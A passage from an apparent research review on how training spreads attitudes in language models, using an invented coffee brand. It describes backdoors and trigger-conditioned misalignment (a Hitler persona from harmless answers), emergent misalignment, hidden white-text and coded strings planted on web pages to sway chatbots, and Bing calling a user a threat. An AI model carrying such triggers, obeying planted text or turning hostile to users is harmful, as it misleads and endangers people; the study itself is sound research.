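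An attitude may spread across a name's attributes more easily than a fact does. The later layers have some chance of discarding "Lisbon" as an answer to whether the coffee is bitter, because it makes no sense there, but "good" is a sensible answer to questions about taste, wages and the founder's character. Over-ripple errors would then be common for attitudes. They would also be harder to notice, because praise for Tarnbrook as an employer reads like an ordinary opinion, while "Syria" as the name of a language is an obvious malfunction. None of these experiments tests this directly. One could test it by using ROME to make a model complete "The taste of Tarnbrook's coffee is" with "wonderful" and then asking it about the warehouse staff.

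The comparison is weaker for deciding which changes are errors. A new fact has logical consequences, so RippleEdits can mark each answer right or wrong. Liking Tarnbrook's coffee implies nothing about its labour record, and people disagree about whether it should affect one's view of the founder. Tests on aliases and unrelated facts also work for attitudes, but tests of logical generalization mostly do not. A developer therefore has to decide how far the attitude should spread before anyone can measure whether it spread too far.

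An opinion also has no single correct wording. ROME searches for a value that makes one short answer likely, whereas Mao and colleagues' models had to write whole sentences that conveyed a certain attitude. Meng and colleagues traced only factual recall, so it is unclear whether opinions depend on the same middle layers. An opinion could depend on the form of the question, or on the character the model is playing, at least as much as on the name.

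Ordinary training also differs from a single edit because it takes many steps and usually changes many layers. The keys and gradients shift along the way, so an overlap measured at the start may be a poor predictor of the overlap at the end. The argument from a name's key is weakest for prompts that never mention the entity. If a model trained to praise Tarnbrook puts a Tarnbrook cup in a story about two sisters, the training has probably changed more than what the model retrieves when "Tarnbrook" appears in a prompt.

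## Training on documents that describe an entity

Most of what a model learns about a company or a person comes from documents, which usually describe the entity without showing how an assistant should talk about it. For example, a news article may report that Tarnbrook's coffee wins prizes, but it doesn't show an assistant recommending the coffee to a user. To learn an attitude from such text, a model has to turn statements about the entity into behaviour. Experiments since 2023 show that models can do this, though not reliably.

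### Chatbots that exist only in descriptions

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One chatbot, Pangolin, was described as answering in German, but the training documents contained no examples of its answers. The test prompt named Pangolin, gave a question about the weather in English, and left the answer blank. A model passed if it answered in German. Since the prompt never mentioned German, the model had to use what it had learned from the descriptions, which is called out-of-context reasoning.

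Berglund and colleagues first trained the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 identical copies of each description. The model then behaved as described in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before training, a difference they attribute to noise. They next had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and training on these paraphrases raised the rate to 17%. Adding 50 sample answers from each of three other chatbots, which the training documents also described, raised it to 37%. The sample answers did not help without the paraphrases.

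The table gives accuracy for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models after training on both paraphrases and sample answers.

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 60% | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 0% | 60% |
| Narwhal | Labels the sentiment of the input | 10% | 10% |
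| Kakapo | Extracts a name from the input | 0% | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Average accuracy for the four sizes of GPT-3, from smallest to largest, was 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%. Quokka inflates these averages because its description contains the exact words of the answer, so a model can pass by reciting them. Without Quokka, the averages are roughly 2%, 2%, 18% and 25%, so the two smaller models rarely succeeded except by reciting. Even the smallest model could recall the descriptions when asked, which suggests that it struggled to act on them. With this prompt, the models never succeeded on Pangolin, the example that later papers usually cite. The largest model's average ranged from 5% to 42% across seven wordings of the prompt.

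A harder test required two steps. Some documents said that a fictional company, Latent, had released Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German, but none connected Latent with German. The model was then asked how Latent's AI assistant would reply. The best model scored 9%. Nearly all the correct answers came from the German task, where GPT-3 answered most questions correctly under one particular wording. By analogy, documents that praise Tarnbrook's founder might do little to improve a model's attitude toward Tarnbrook itself, at least in models of that period. Accuracy rose with size, and current models are far more capable than GPT-3, so they may well make such connections more often.

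Real documents also contradict one another. Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots to two invented news sources. For 40 of them, they added unattributed descriptions that agreed with one source, TechNews, three times out of four. When they asked about the other 20, the model gave TechNews's version 92% of the time. It had learned which source to follow, though it only had to recall the descriptions, not act on them. A model might similarly learn to discount Tarnbrook's press releases if independent reviews often contradicted them.

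Descriptions can also make a behaviour easier to learn later. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small LLaMA model to write film reviews as Pangolin. A review earned up to one point for positive sentiment and ten more if it was in German, which the prompt never mentioned. After 500 steps, models previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, while models without that training never learned to do so. German also became slightly more common when the prompt named other chatbots. For one described as speaking French, the increase was about a tenth as large as for Pangolin.

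Grok's praise of Musk may have arisen this way. In July 2025, many articles reported that Grok looked up Musk's opinions before answering. If xAI's later training rewarded answers loyal to Musk even occasionally, a model trained on those articles might have learned to give such answers sooner. Nobody outside xAI can check whether this happened.

### Facts that no document states

In Berglund's experiments, the training documents always stated the relevant facts. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used only clues. It gave five well-known cities codenames and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city. The simplest examples gave the city's approximate distance from another city, such as "City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney." Every comparison city was at least 2,000 km away, so each clue alone revealed little about the city's location.

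When asked which city a codename such as "City 50337" (Paris) stood for, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They also put a 57% probability on the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The untrained model essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the distance clues in its prompt and did not let it reason step by step. Cohen and colleagues' editing experiments found the opposite, with a new fact more useful in the prompt than in the weights. A model can easily use a fact stated in its prompt, but it is much harder to combine hundreds of distances without written reasoning.

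The models could also learn a slight tendency. In another task, they predicted tosses of biased coins, some landing heads 70% of the time and others 80%. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The fine-tuned models were poor at stating the exact bias, but researchers could identify the right coin from the probabilities given by 30 of the 32 models.

An attitude could form in a similar way. Suppose thousands of documents each mention in passing that a café has switched from another roaster to Tarnbrook. A filter that removes praise for Tarnbrook would let them all through, but a model trained on them might still come to rate the coffee highly. This would be harder with real training data than in the experiment, because the clues would be less uniform and most documents would be irrelevant. Treutlein and colleagues also found that results varied between runs and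 were worst when the training examples contained no codename that the model could link to what it learned.

### From the behaviour back to the name

If a model has read that Pangolin answers in German, it might also infer from German answers that it is Pangolin. But being able to go from a name to a description does not guarantee that a model can do the reverse. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on a sentence saying that a man was mayor of a town in 2014 did not give his name when the prompt began with the office.

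Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested the reverse inference, from a chatbot's behavior to its name, with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They fine-tuned both on questions and answers describing Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave the models conversations in which the assistant had already behaved like one of the three, and asked for the assistant's name. After one or more German answers, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did not reliably identify Albatross or Axolotl, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

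GPT-4o also called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any German. Its training had described Pangolin and two other chatbots in general terms. Pangolin's advantage over the other two may therefore come partly from a bias toward that name. The German answers still had an effect, raising the rate from 49% to 84%.

Imran and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to use more words that begin with vowels, in seven rounds. In a copy that had first learned the descriptions, about 50% of words began with vowels after four rounds, while a copy without them took all seven rounds to reach that level. This agrees with the film-review experiment. But the model called itself Axolotl most often after the second round and less often later, even as it behaved more like Axolotl. The descriptions sped up the training, but it is unclear whether they did so because the model recognised the character.

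A model can also apply to itself what it reads about AI in general. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while extra documents about misbehaving AI raised the scores. Later training as an assistant weakened both effects but did not remove them. A later section covers documents that developers can write to explain a model's own preferences.

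### One constant push

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for what changes inside a model in experiments like these. They repeated the city task and three others on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, using LoRA. In one of the other tasks, they trained the model to pick the risky option in made-up scenarios, without labeling which option was risky. They then tested whether it would describe itself as a risk-taker.

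LoRA's add-on to a layer's weights, W, is the product of two smaller grids of numbers, B and A. If h is the layer's input, then

output = Wh + BAh

The second term is the change due to training. It could differ for every input, and in these experiments the grids were large enough for it to point in up to 64 independent directions. A constant steering vector, v, is much simpler, because it adds the same numbers whatever the input:

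output = Wh + v

Wang and colleagues give three main pieces of evidence that LoRA had learned something close to a constant steering vector. First, they measured the change LoRA made on the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson chasing an enemy fleet. They left out one task, which had a trigger. For every other task, almost all of the 40 changes lay along nearly the same line. Training had therefore changed how the layer processed naval history in the same direction as it changed how the layer processed the training text.

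This comparison ignored the size of each change and whether it pointed forwards or backwards along the line, so it does not yet show a constant push. In the second test, they averaged the changes into one vector and added it to the original model at a fixed strength. This reproduced some of the generalisation on a task where the model had to identify a mathematical function from examples, though less reliably than LoRA. In the third test, they trained a steering vector directly, without LoRA. It matched or outperformed LoRA on every task except the one with a trigger.

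Some of the vectors also had a recognizable meaning. The vector from a model trained to play safe was closest to words such as "cautious" and to words for "reduce" in several languages, though "clarinet" was also among the ten closest words. The vector for Tokyo had no recognizable meaning.

A ROME edit has nearly the same form as a constant steering vector, except that its effect depends on the overlap between keys. The two would be equivalent if that overlap were 1 for every input.

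### Why the push reaches other questions

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents general concepts such as risk and uses them in many of its later computations. Pushing the model toward one of these concepts improves its answers to the training questions and shifts every other answer that depends on the concept. If all the training answers need the same shift, nothing in the data rewards limiting the shift to certain questions.

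The size of the effect depends on how much each answer relies on the concept. A rough approximation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a favourable answer divided by the chance of any other:

new log-odds = old log-odds + push × sensitivity of the question

In the invented Tarnbrook figures from the first section, training raised praise for the coffee's taste from 20% to 90%, an increase of 3.6 in log-odds. If a question about Tarnbrook as an employer were equally sensitive to the training, favourable answers would rise from 30% to 94%. At half the sensitivity, they would rise to 72%. Answers to a question about the boiling point of water would hardly change, because its sensitivity would be near zero.

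The rival's coffee would also go from 40% to 96% at full sensitivity. A constant push toward approval therefore makes a model praise everyone. It cannot by itself explain why the model would rate one brand or person above the others, which requires an effect that depends on the name.

Wang and colleagues added their vectors for cities and functions only where the codename appeared in the text, so a vector could affect any question about City 50337 but could not change how the model handled text without the codename. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, also limit the effect to text containing the trained names. They train only the numbers that represent newly invented names and freeze the rest of the model. Ordinary LoRA can affect text that doesn't contain the name, as the change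 on the naval passage shows, though Wang and colleagues do not report how strong that change was.

### Behaviour that appears only under a trigger

In Wang and colleagues' remaining task, a model learned to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger phrase and safe options otherwise. A single vector produced this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the trained kind, even though the vector was added at the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present.

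Their tentative explanation involves attention, the part of the model that lets one token draw on information from earlier ones. The last token produces a query, q, and each earlier token has a key, k. (These keys are different from the ones in ROME's store.) The better the query matches a key, the more information the last token takes from that position. If the steering vector shifts the query by a fixed amount, d, the match becomes

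(q + d) · k = q · k + d · k

The shift is the same for every prompt, but the extra term, d · k, is large only for tokens whose keys point in the direction of d. If the trigger is such a token, the last token now draws information from it that favours the risky option. Without a trigger, the extra term stays small and little changes.

To test this, Wang and colleagues kept the steering vector but restored the original model's queries at the last token. The trigger stopped working when they did this in every layer, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. The model also failed this task's test of out-of-context reasoning, which was to report that it had a trigger, and did worse than the untrained model.

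Even if training adds the same vector to every prompt, the attitude need not appear in every answer, because a brand name could act as a trigger. A vector that makes the model detect "Tarnbrook" would produce praise when the name appears and have little effect elsewhere. The name would work much like the trigger words in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments.

It is unclear whether the explanation extends to Pangolin. Wang and colleagues did not test chatbot descriptions, and they taught Gemma one city or function at a time. Berglund's models learned seven behaviours together, and a single vector that made a model answer in German would not also make it give calling codes. The models would need either a separate vector for each name or one that makes the model look up whichever name is in the prompt. Results from one 12-billion-parameter model are also weak evidence about learning in much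 larger models.

### Chatbots and Kevin Roose

Press coverage resembles Berglund's paraphrases because many articles describe the same event in different words. In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. The chatbot, which also used its internal codename, Sydney, declared its love for Roose and insisted that he did not love his wife. The conversation received wide coverage. Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot, which angered many users.

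Later chatbots turned out to be hostile to Roose, who described his attempts to repair his reputation with them in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024). In a newsletter about that article, Bhargava reports that Meta's Llama 3 answered "I hate Kevin Roose" when Roose asked how it felt about him. Another account says an X user got a rant about Roose from the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was writing as Sydney.

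That rant is the best evidence that training data was responsible, because it came from the base version of Llama 3.1, which had only gone through pretraining. A base model has no search tool of its own, so the hostility came from the weights unless the prompt supplied it. Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, argues that every article, post and comment about Sydney makes the character easier for later models to reproduce. He notes that the most striking examples came from this base model, not the version trained as an assistant. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) also attributes the character's survival to texts that spread through social networks, blogs and the press into later training data.

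But a base model continues whatever document it receives. If the prompt sets up Sydney as the speaker, a rant about Roose may just be a likely continuation. In that case, the model has learned what Sydney would say about him, which is different from disfavouring him in its default persona.

The model also did not copy its hostility from the original conversation, in which Sydney professed love. Bhargava's explanation is that the model inferred from scattered clues that Roose was an enemy of AI, which would be out-of-context reasoning, as with City 50337. A simpler possibility is that angry users wrote hostile things about Roose online and the model learned to imitate them. Someone with access to the training data could look for such posts.

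Live search can produce hostility much faster than training. In February 2023, a user named Marvin von Hagen published Bing's hidden instructions on Twitter. When he asked the chatbot about himself five days later, it searched the web, found his post and called him a threat. Microsoft is very unlikely to have retrained the model on his post in that time. The timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* includes a similar case from the same week, when Bing reacted badly after a user gave it a news article about itself.

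Some of the remedies Roose tried also worked through text that the chatbots read while answering. According to Bhargava, one was white text on a white web page, which chatbots could read but people could not see. Another was a coded string of characters that completely changed a chatbot's answer about Roose. Neither method changes a model's weights, so a chatbot that doesn't read the added text could still give answers as hostile as before.

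Over time, though, text from the web can become training data. The New York Times quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, as saying that text a model memorises is "memorialized in the language model". Articles reporting that chatbots hate Roose also connect AI with hostility to him, and a later model may train on them.

None of these accounts includes how often chatbots were hostile to Roose or whether they treated comparable journalists better. A researcher could ask open models about Roose and several other technology columnists, with search off and no mention of Sydney. A model whose training data ends before February 2023 could serve as the comparison because it would not have been trained on the coverage. If only the later models were more hostile to Roose than to the other columnists, the coverage would be the most likely cause. The researcher could then turn search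 back on to measure how much current web pages add to the hostility.

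## Training a model on a persona

The model that ranted about Kevin Roose was writing as Sydney, so the hostility may have belonged to that character and not to the default persona, the assistant a model presents when nobody asks for another character. A developer can also train a character into the default persona, which may then take on the character's attitudes.

Suppose Tarnbrook's founder is famous, and a document says she drinks only Tarnbrook coffee. Training a model on the document teaches it something about her. To train the model to speak as her, a developer would instead write exchanges in which a user asks what the assistant drinks in the morning and the assistant answers "Tarnbrook, black." The exchanges don't have to name her.

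A model trained on documents has to turn a description into behaviour, as Berglund's models did with Pangolin. Training on the exchanges teaches the behaviour directly, and the model may then infer what kind of speaker would give such answers. If it infers that the speaker is the founder, its answers about the rivals she has insulted and the party she supports may change too, because it learned about both in pretraining.

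### Characters in stories

Training on text about someone else can also change how the assistant speaks as itself. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models learned to write short stories about people helping each other with everyday tasks. In one set, the helper's body language suggests that they enjoy spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support, but they never say so and give good advice on both. A second set reverses the preference, and a third gives no hint of one.

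The researchers trained copies of Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, each on 4,000 stories from a single set, then asked them to choose between tasks. Some choices were between the two tasks in the stories. Others, which the training did not cover, were between logic puzzles and comforting media such as romance novels.

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic over comforting media |
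|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No hint of a preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Compared with stories that gave no hint of the character's attitude to spreadsheets, stories where the character liked them raised the score by 23 points in the first column and 25 in the second, so the liking carried over in full. Stories where the character disliked them lowered the score by 27 points in the first column but only 4 in the second. The assistant had adopted an invented human's preference, although it still identified itself as an AI.

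The assistant picks up more from characters who resemble it. In one experiment, helpful characters had one odd habit, such as bringing up bees, and dismissive characters had another, such as bringing up crows. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The researchers also swapped the habits, in case one was easier to learn. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it adopted the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters' habit. A story in which a polite barista is delighted to see a Tarnbrook bag might therefore make the assistant favor the brand more than a story in which a rude customer praises it at length.

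### Emergent misalignment

Much of the research on trained personas grew out of work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one subject makes it behave harmfully more often on prompts about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also requires that the harmful content lie outside the trained subject and that the increase reflect a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Two models may give misaligned answers at the same rate but be misaligned in entirely different ways.

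*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. The feature that best steered the original model toward misaligned answers also responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Among prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, it responded most to those that try to change the character the assistant plays. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

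*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in four open models. Misaligned training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the text behind these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, training a model to give bad medical advice makes it misbehave on other subjects because it learns to act like a villain in general.

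Milder personas may spread even more easily. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to flatter users who asked legal questions, the models flattered users about as often on other subjects. Unsafe advice spread less completely to other subjects.

### Ninety harmless answers

Emergent misalignment usually starts with harmful training data, but *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) uses answers that look harmless. Its data contains 90 questions for the assistant, with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography. For example, the assistant names Wagner as its favourite composer.

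Many people like Wagner, and each of the other answers is just as innocuous on its own, but together they fit Hitler. If each answer were twice as likely to come from Hitler as from some other speaker, 30 independent answers together would be 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as likely to come from Hitler. Fine-tuning does not explicitly calculate these odds, but making the model answer as Hitler is an efficient way to fit the data because it would raise the probability of all 90 answers at once.

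After this training, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler when Betley and colleagues asked for its full name, its parents' names, its birthplace and its doctor's name. It also expressed extreme views on standard tests of misalignment, which are unrelated to composers or other biographical details.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version in which the behaviour appears only when a cue is present. All 90 questions about the biography ask for the answer in an unusual format, between two tags. The other 3,000 training examples are general requests and school maths problems with answers written by the model itself, so the biography makes up only 2.9% of the examples.

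Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained new copies of GPT-4.1 on this data. When the prompt asked for the tagged format, 31% of the replies to "What is your name?" contained "Hitler". They also asked the models eight open questions, on subjects such as making money quickly and what they would wish for, and 11% of the answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for the format. The models showed no unusual behaviour when it didn't.

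Testing the same model without the cue is a good control because only the prompt differs. But it doesn't show how much of the 11% is due to Hitler in particular. A copy trained on 90 answers from a harmless person's life, in the same format, would help settle that.

### A character or an association

It is less clear that the model has adopted a character. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (*An Investigation of Model Coherence*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data and asked it 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose questions with clear answers or high stakes, so that a coherent model would have little reason to contradict itself. When asked who it was, the model often replied that it was the chancellor of Germany or something similar, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked, "Who am I?"

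Someone playing Hitler would not usually tell the other person, "You are Hitler." Graham and colleagues conclude that the model has no coherent Hitler persona and instead brings up Hitler and Nazi concepts in any context. A version trained with the formatting cue showed the same confusion when the cue was present. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because it solved 95% of a set of school maths problems after training, compared with 94% before.

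A constant push toward the concept of Hitler, like the steering vectors in Wang's experiments, would explain the model's answer to "Who am I?" better than a persona would. The model still had to infer whom its training answers described, much as GPT-3.5 inferred that City 50337 was Paris. Those answers are individually harmless and presumably do not include Hitler's name, so leaked training text would not explain the model's answer.

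If a model trained on a Hitler persona learns to speak as Hitler, its attitudes toward other people should change too. It should be hostile to Winston Churchill, for instance, because Hitler was. If it only learns to mention Hitler more often, it might describe Churchill as it did before. Asking about Hitler's allies and enemies, without mentioning Hitler, would therefore be a better test than asking the model its name. The model could also do both, playing the character in some answers and only mentioning Hitler in others.

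### How well a cue confines a persona

Dubiński and colleagues tried to keep the Hitler persona from appearing even with the tagged format. During training they added a system prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", to give the model another explanation for the strange answers. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. It mostly worked when the test had no system prompt, and seven of the ten models then called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies.

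With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%, compared with the original 31%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", produced substantial rates in some models. The models had evidently tied the persona partly to the prompt's wording, not only to its meaning. A different training prompt, about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century figure might, worked much better, with the persona returning only under very similar prompts.

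The subject of a conversation can also act as a cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Similarly, a model trained on a little praise for Tarnbrook and plenty of ordinary data might seem neutral except when a user mentions breakfast.

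### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT's use of goblins in metaphors, described in the first section, is a verbal habit rather than an attitude toward an entity. The case belongs here because a reward meant for one persona changed the model's answers outside that persona, and because OpenAI could inspect the training.

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to check for them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

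After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. Its system prompt describes an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

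The prompt itself could account for some of this, because playful language sometimes includes goblins. To see whether training contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with these words. If the words had no effect on the reward, this would happen in about half.

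This percentage does not show how large the advantage was. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may not have favoured the goblins themselves.

The audit did not explain why mentions had also grown by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt. If goblins were 78 times as common under Nerdy throughout, the spread ratio would be only 1/78, or about 0.01. But the 97.5% of responses that did not use Nerdy contained a third of all goblin mentions, though some of those users had presumably asked about goblins. The result may also depend on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues reproduced goblin training on small open models and found that the habit spread much further from some system prompts than from others.

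### Why the habit outlived the personality

OpenAI explains this as a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often in its answers during training. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention them.

When developers reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning data, a habit in those answers can appear outside the condition that produced it. The model learns from an answer that mentions goblins even if no reward favours goblins any more. If developers also pair that answer with a different prompt, the model learns to mention goblins there too.

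Training on a model's typical answers would roughly preserve a habit. The habit grows only if the answers developers select contain it more often than the model's average answer does. If the selected answers mentioned goblins 20% more often than the model did on average, and the model fully matched them after each round of training, goblins would be about 2.5 times as common after five rounds (1.2⁵). These figures are invented to show how a slight preference can build up over several rounds.

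OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

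For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as telling the model not to mention goblins or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. This suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

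The reused answers are a likely reason the habit continued after the personality ended, but OpenAI's account does not separate their effect from the reward's. GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning may have included the faulty reward for a time. Training one copy without the reward and another without the reused answers would show which mattered more.

The goblins show that a reward given under one system prompt can change a model's answers under others, and that retiring the prompt does not undo the change. An attitude could spread in the same way. If a retailer rewarded enthusiasm for Tarnbrook only when its assistant was playing a barista, the ordinary assistant might also become slightly more enthusiastic about the brand. The effect could be smaller than with goblins, because a metaphor fits into almost any answer, while praise for a coffee needs a relevant topic.

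Grok's favouritism toward Musk could have spread this way too. If xAI had rewarded loyalty to Musk only under the prompt for the public X account, some of that loyalty might have appeared in other contexts, such as CivAI's demo, where two Grok models picked him over Gandhi. There is no public evidence that xAI gave such a reward.

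## From liking certain cheeses or teams to broader values

The 90 answers that led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler fit one man's life, but most sets of likes are much less specific. Millions of people support a sports team from the American South, and they don't all vote the same way, so a list of such teams is weak evidence about a speaker's other beliefs. Two experiments from 2026 trained models on bare likes of this kind, one on sports teams and the other on cheeses, and then tested the models on politics and other unrelated subjects.

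### A hundred favourite teams

Terry used LoRA to fine-tune two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba. Every training example pairs the question "What's your favorite sports team?" with only a team's name. Terry trained one copy on 99 answers from Southern states and the other on 98 from coastal states. The answers include professional and well-known college teams, with each college sport counted separately, so three of them are Clemson University teams.

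Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. To test this, Terry used nine questions, fixed in advance, on subjects such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties, each answered with a rating from 0 to 9. Terry recorded the probabilities the model gave to its five most likely answers, which is more informative than a single reply.

On eight of the nine questions, the untrained model put more than 95% of the probability on one number. Both fine-tuned copies spread the probability over several numbers, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. The two copies mostly moved together, as the first section described. For example, the untrained model rated its support for gay marriage at 9, while both copies occasionally answered 1. On support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, the untrained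 model answered 5 and both copies often answered 0.

Terry suggests two explanations, and each fits a different example better. The first is that the model has learned to voice opinions, which might well move it from a neutral 5 to one end of the scale. That doesn't explain the answers on gay marriage, where the untrained model already gave the strongest rating available. The second is that the model has become less coherent. This explains the gay marriage answers, because random answers would pull a 9 down, but randomness should scatter a 5 in both directions.

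The models' explanations of their ratings are direct evidence of incoherence. Terry took the most surprising ratings, presented each one to the model as its own answer, and asked 50 times why it had chosen that number. Sometimes the model defended the rating. Other times it withdrew it ("My response should have been a 9") or argued for the opposite view. The coastal copy explained a top rating for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The copies had similar trouble explaining ratings that matched the untrained model's, so the confusion was not limited to their new opinions.

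The format of the training data may also have contributed. The data gives nearly 100 different answers to the same question, and a model can fit that only by spreading its probability over many short answers. It could then do the same when someone asks for a number from 0 to 9, whatever the subject. The format also gives the model no believable speaker to imitate, because a real person would not name 99 different teams as their favourite.

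Several Southern states, including Florida and Georgia, are also on the coast, and Terry does not say whether the coastal list leaves them out. If the list includes them, the two copies learned some of the same answers.

The experiment lacks a third copy trained on favourites with no regional meaning, such as colours or teams drawn at random from the whole country. This control probably wouldn't support Terry's prediction, because comparing the Southern copy with the coastal one already cancels whatever they have in common, and little difference remained. But it would help explain the shift they shared. If a copy trained on favourite colours also turned against ICE, neither sport nor geography would be responsible. The training might, for instance, act as a constant steering vector toward stating opinions, which would move all three copies alike. Asking about harmless topics would also help.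 If the copies' ratings of jigsaw puzzles spread out as much as their ratings of gay marriage, the change would have little to do with politics.

### Likes that reveal more about the speaker

Training a model on tastes can shift its politics in the expected direction when the training answers contain more than a name. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 conversational questions about music, such as a request for a song for a long drive. The answers came from a working-class American conservative who prefers country music in one version, and from a progressive who listens to pop, indie and hip-hop in the other. The first version moved the model's answers on unrelated subjects to the right, and the second moved them to the left.

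Some of the changes were drastic. When Graham and colleagues asked the models eight open questions about their views on particular groups of people, 51% of the conservative music model's answers were extreme, compared with none of the untrained model's.

The speaker's voice seems to matter as well as their tastes. When the researchers rewrote the answers in ChatGPT's usual tone but kept the content, the political shift weakened. A list of team names has no voice, which may be why Terry's copies did not divide along party lines. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments used different models and political tests.

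Graham and colleagues also ran the kind of control that Terry's experiment lacks, though only for a separate set of models trained on economics. They trained these models on right-wing, left-wing or balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. Even the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right of where it started. Some of the right-wing model's shift therefore came from training on economics at all, and comparing that model only with the untrained one would have attributed this part to the slant of the answers. Answers to questions with no political content, including one about jigsaw puzzles, barely changed.

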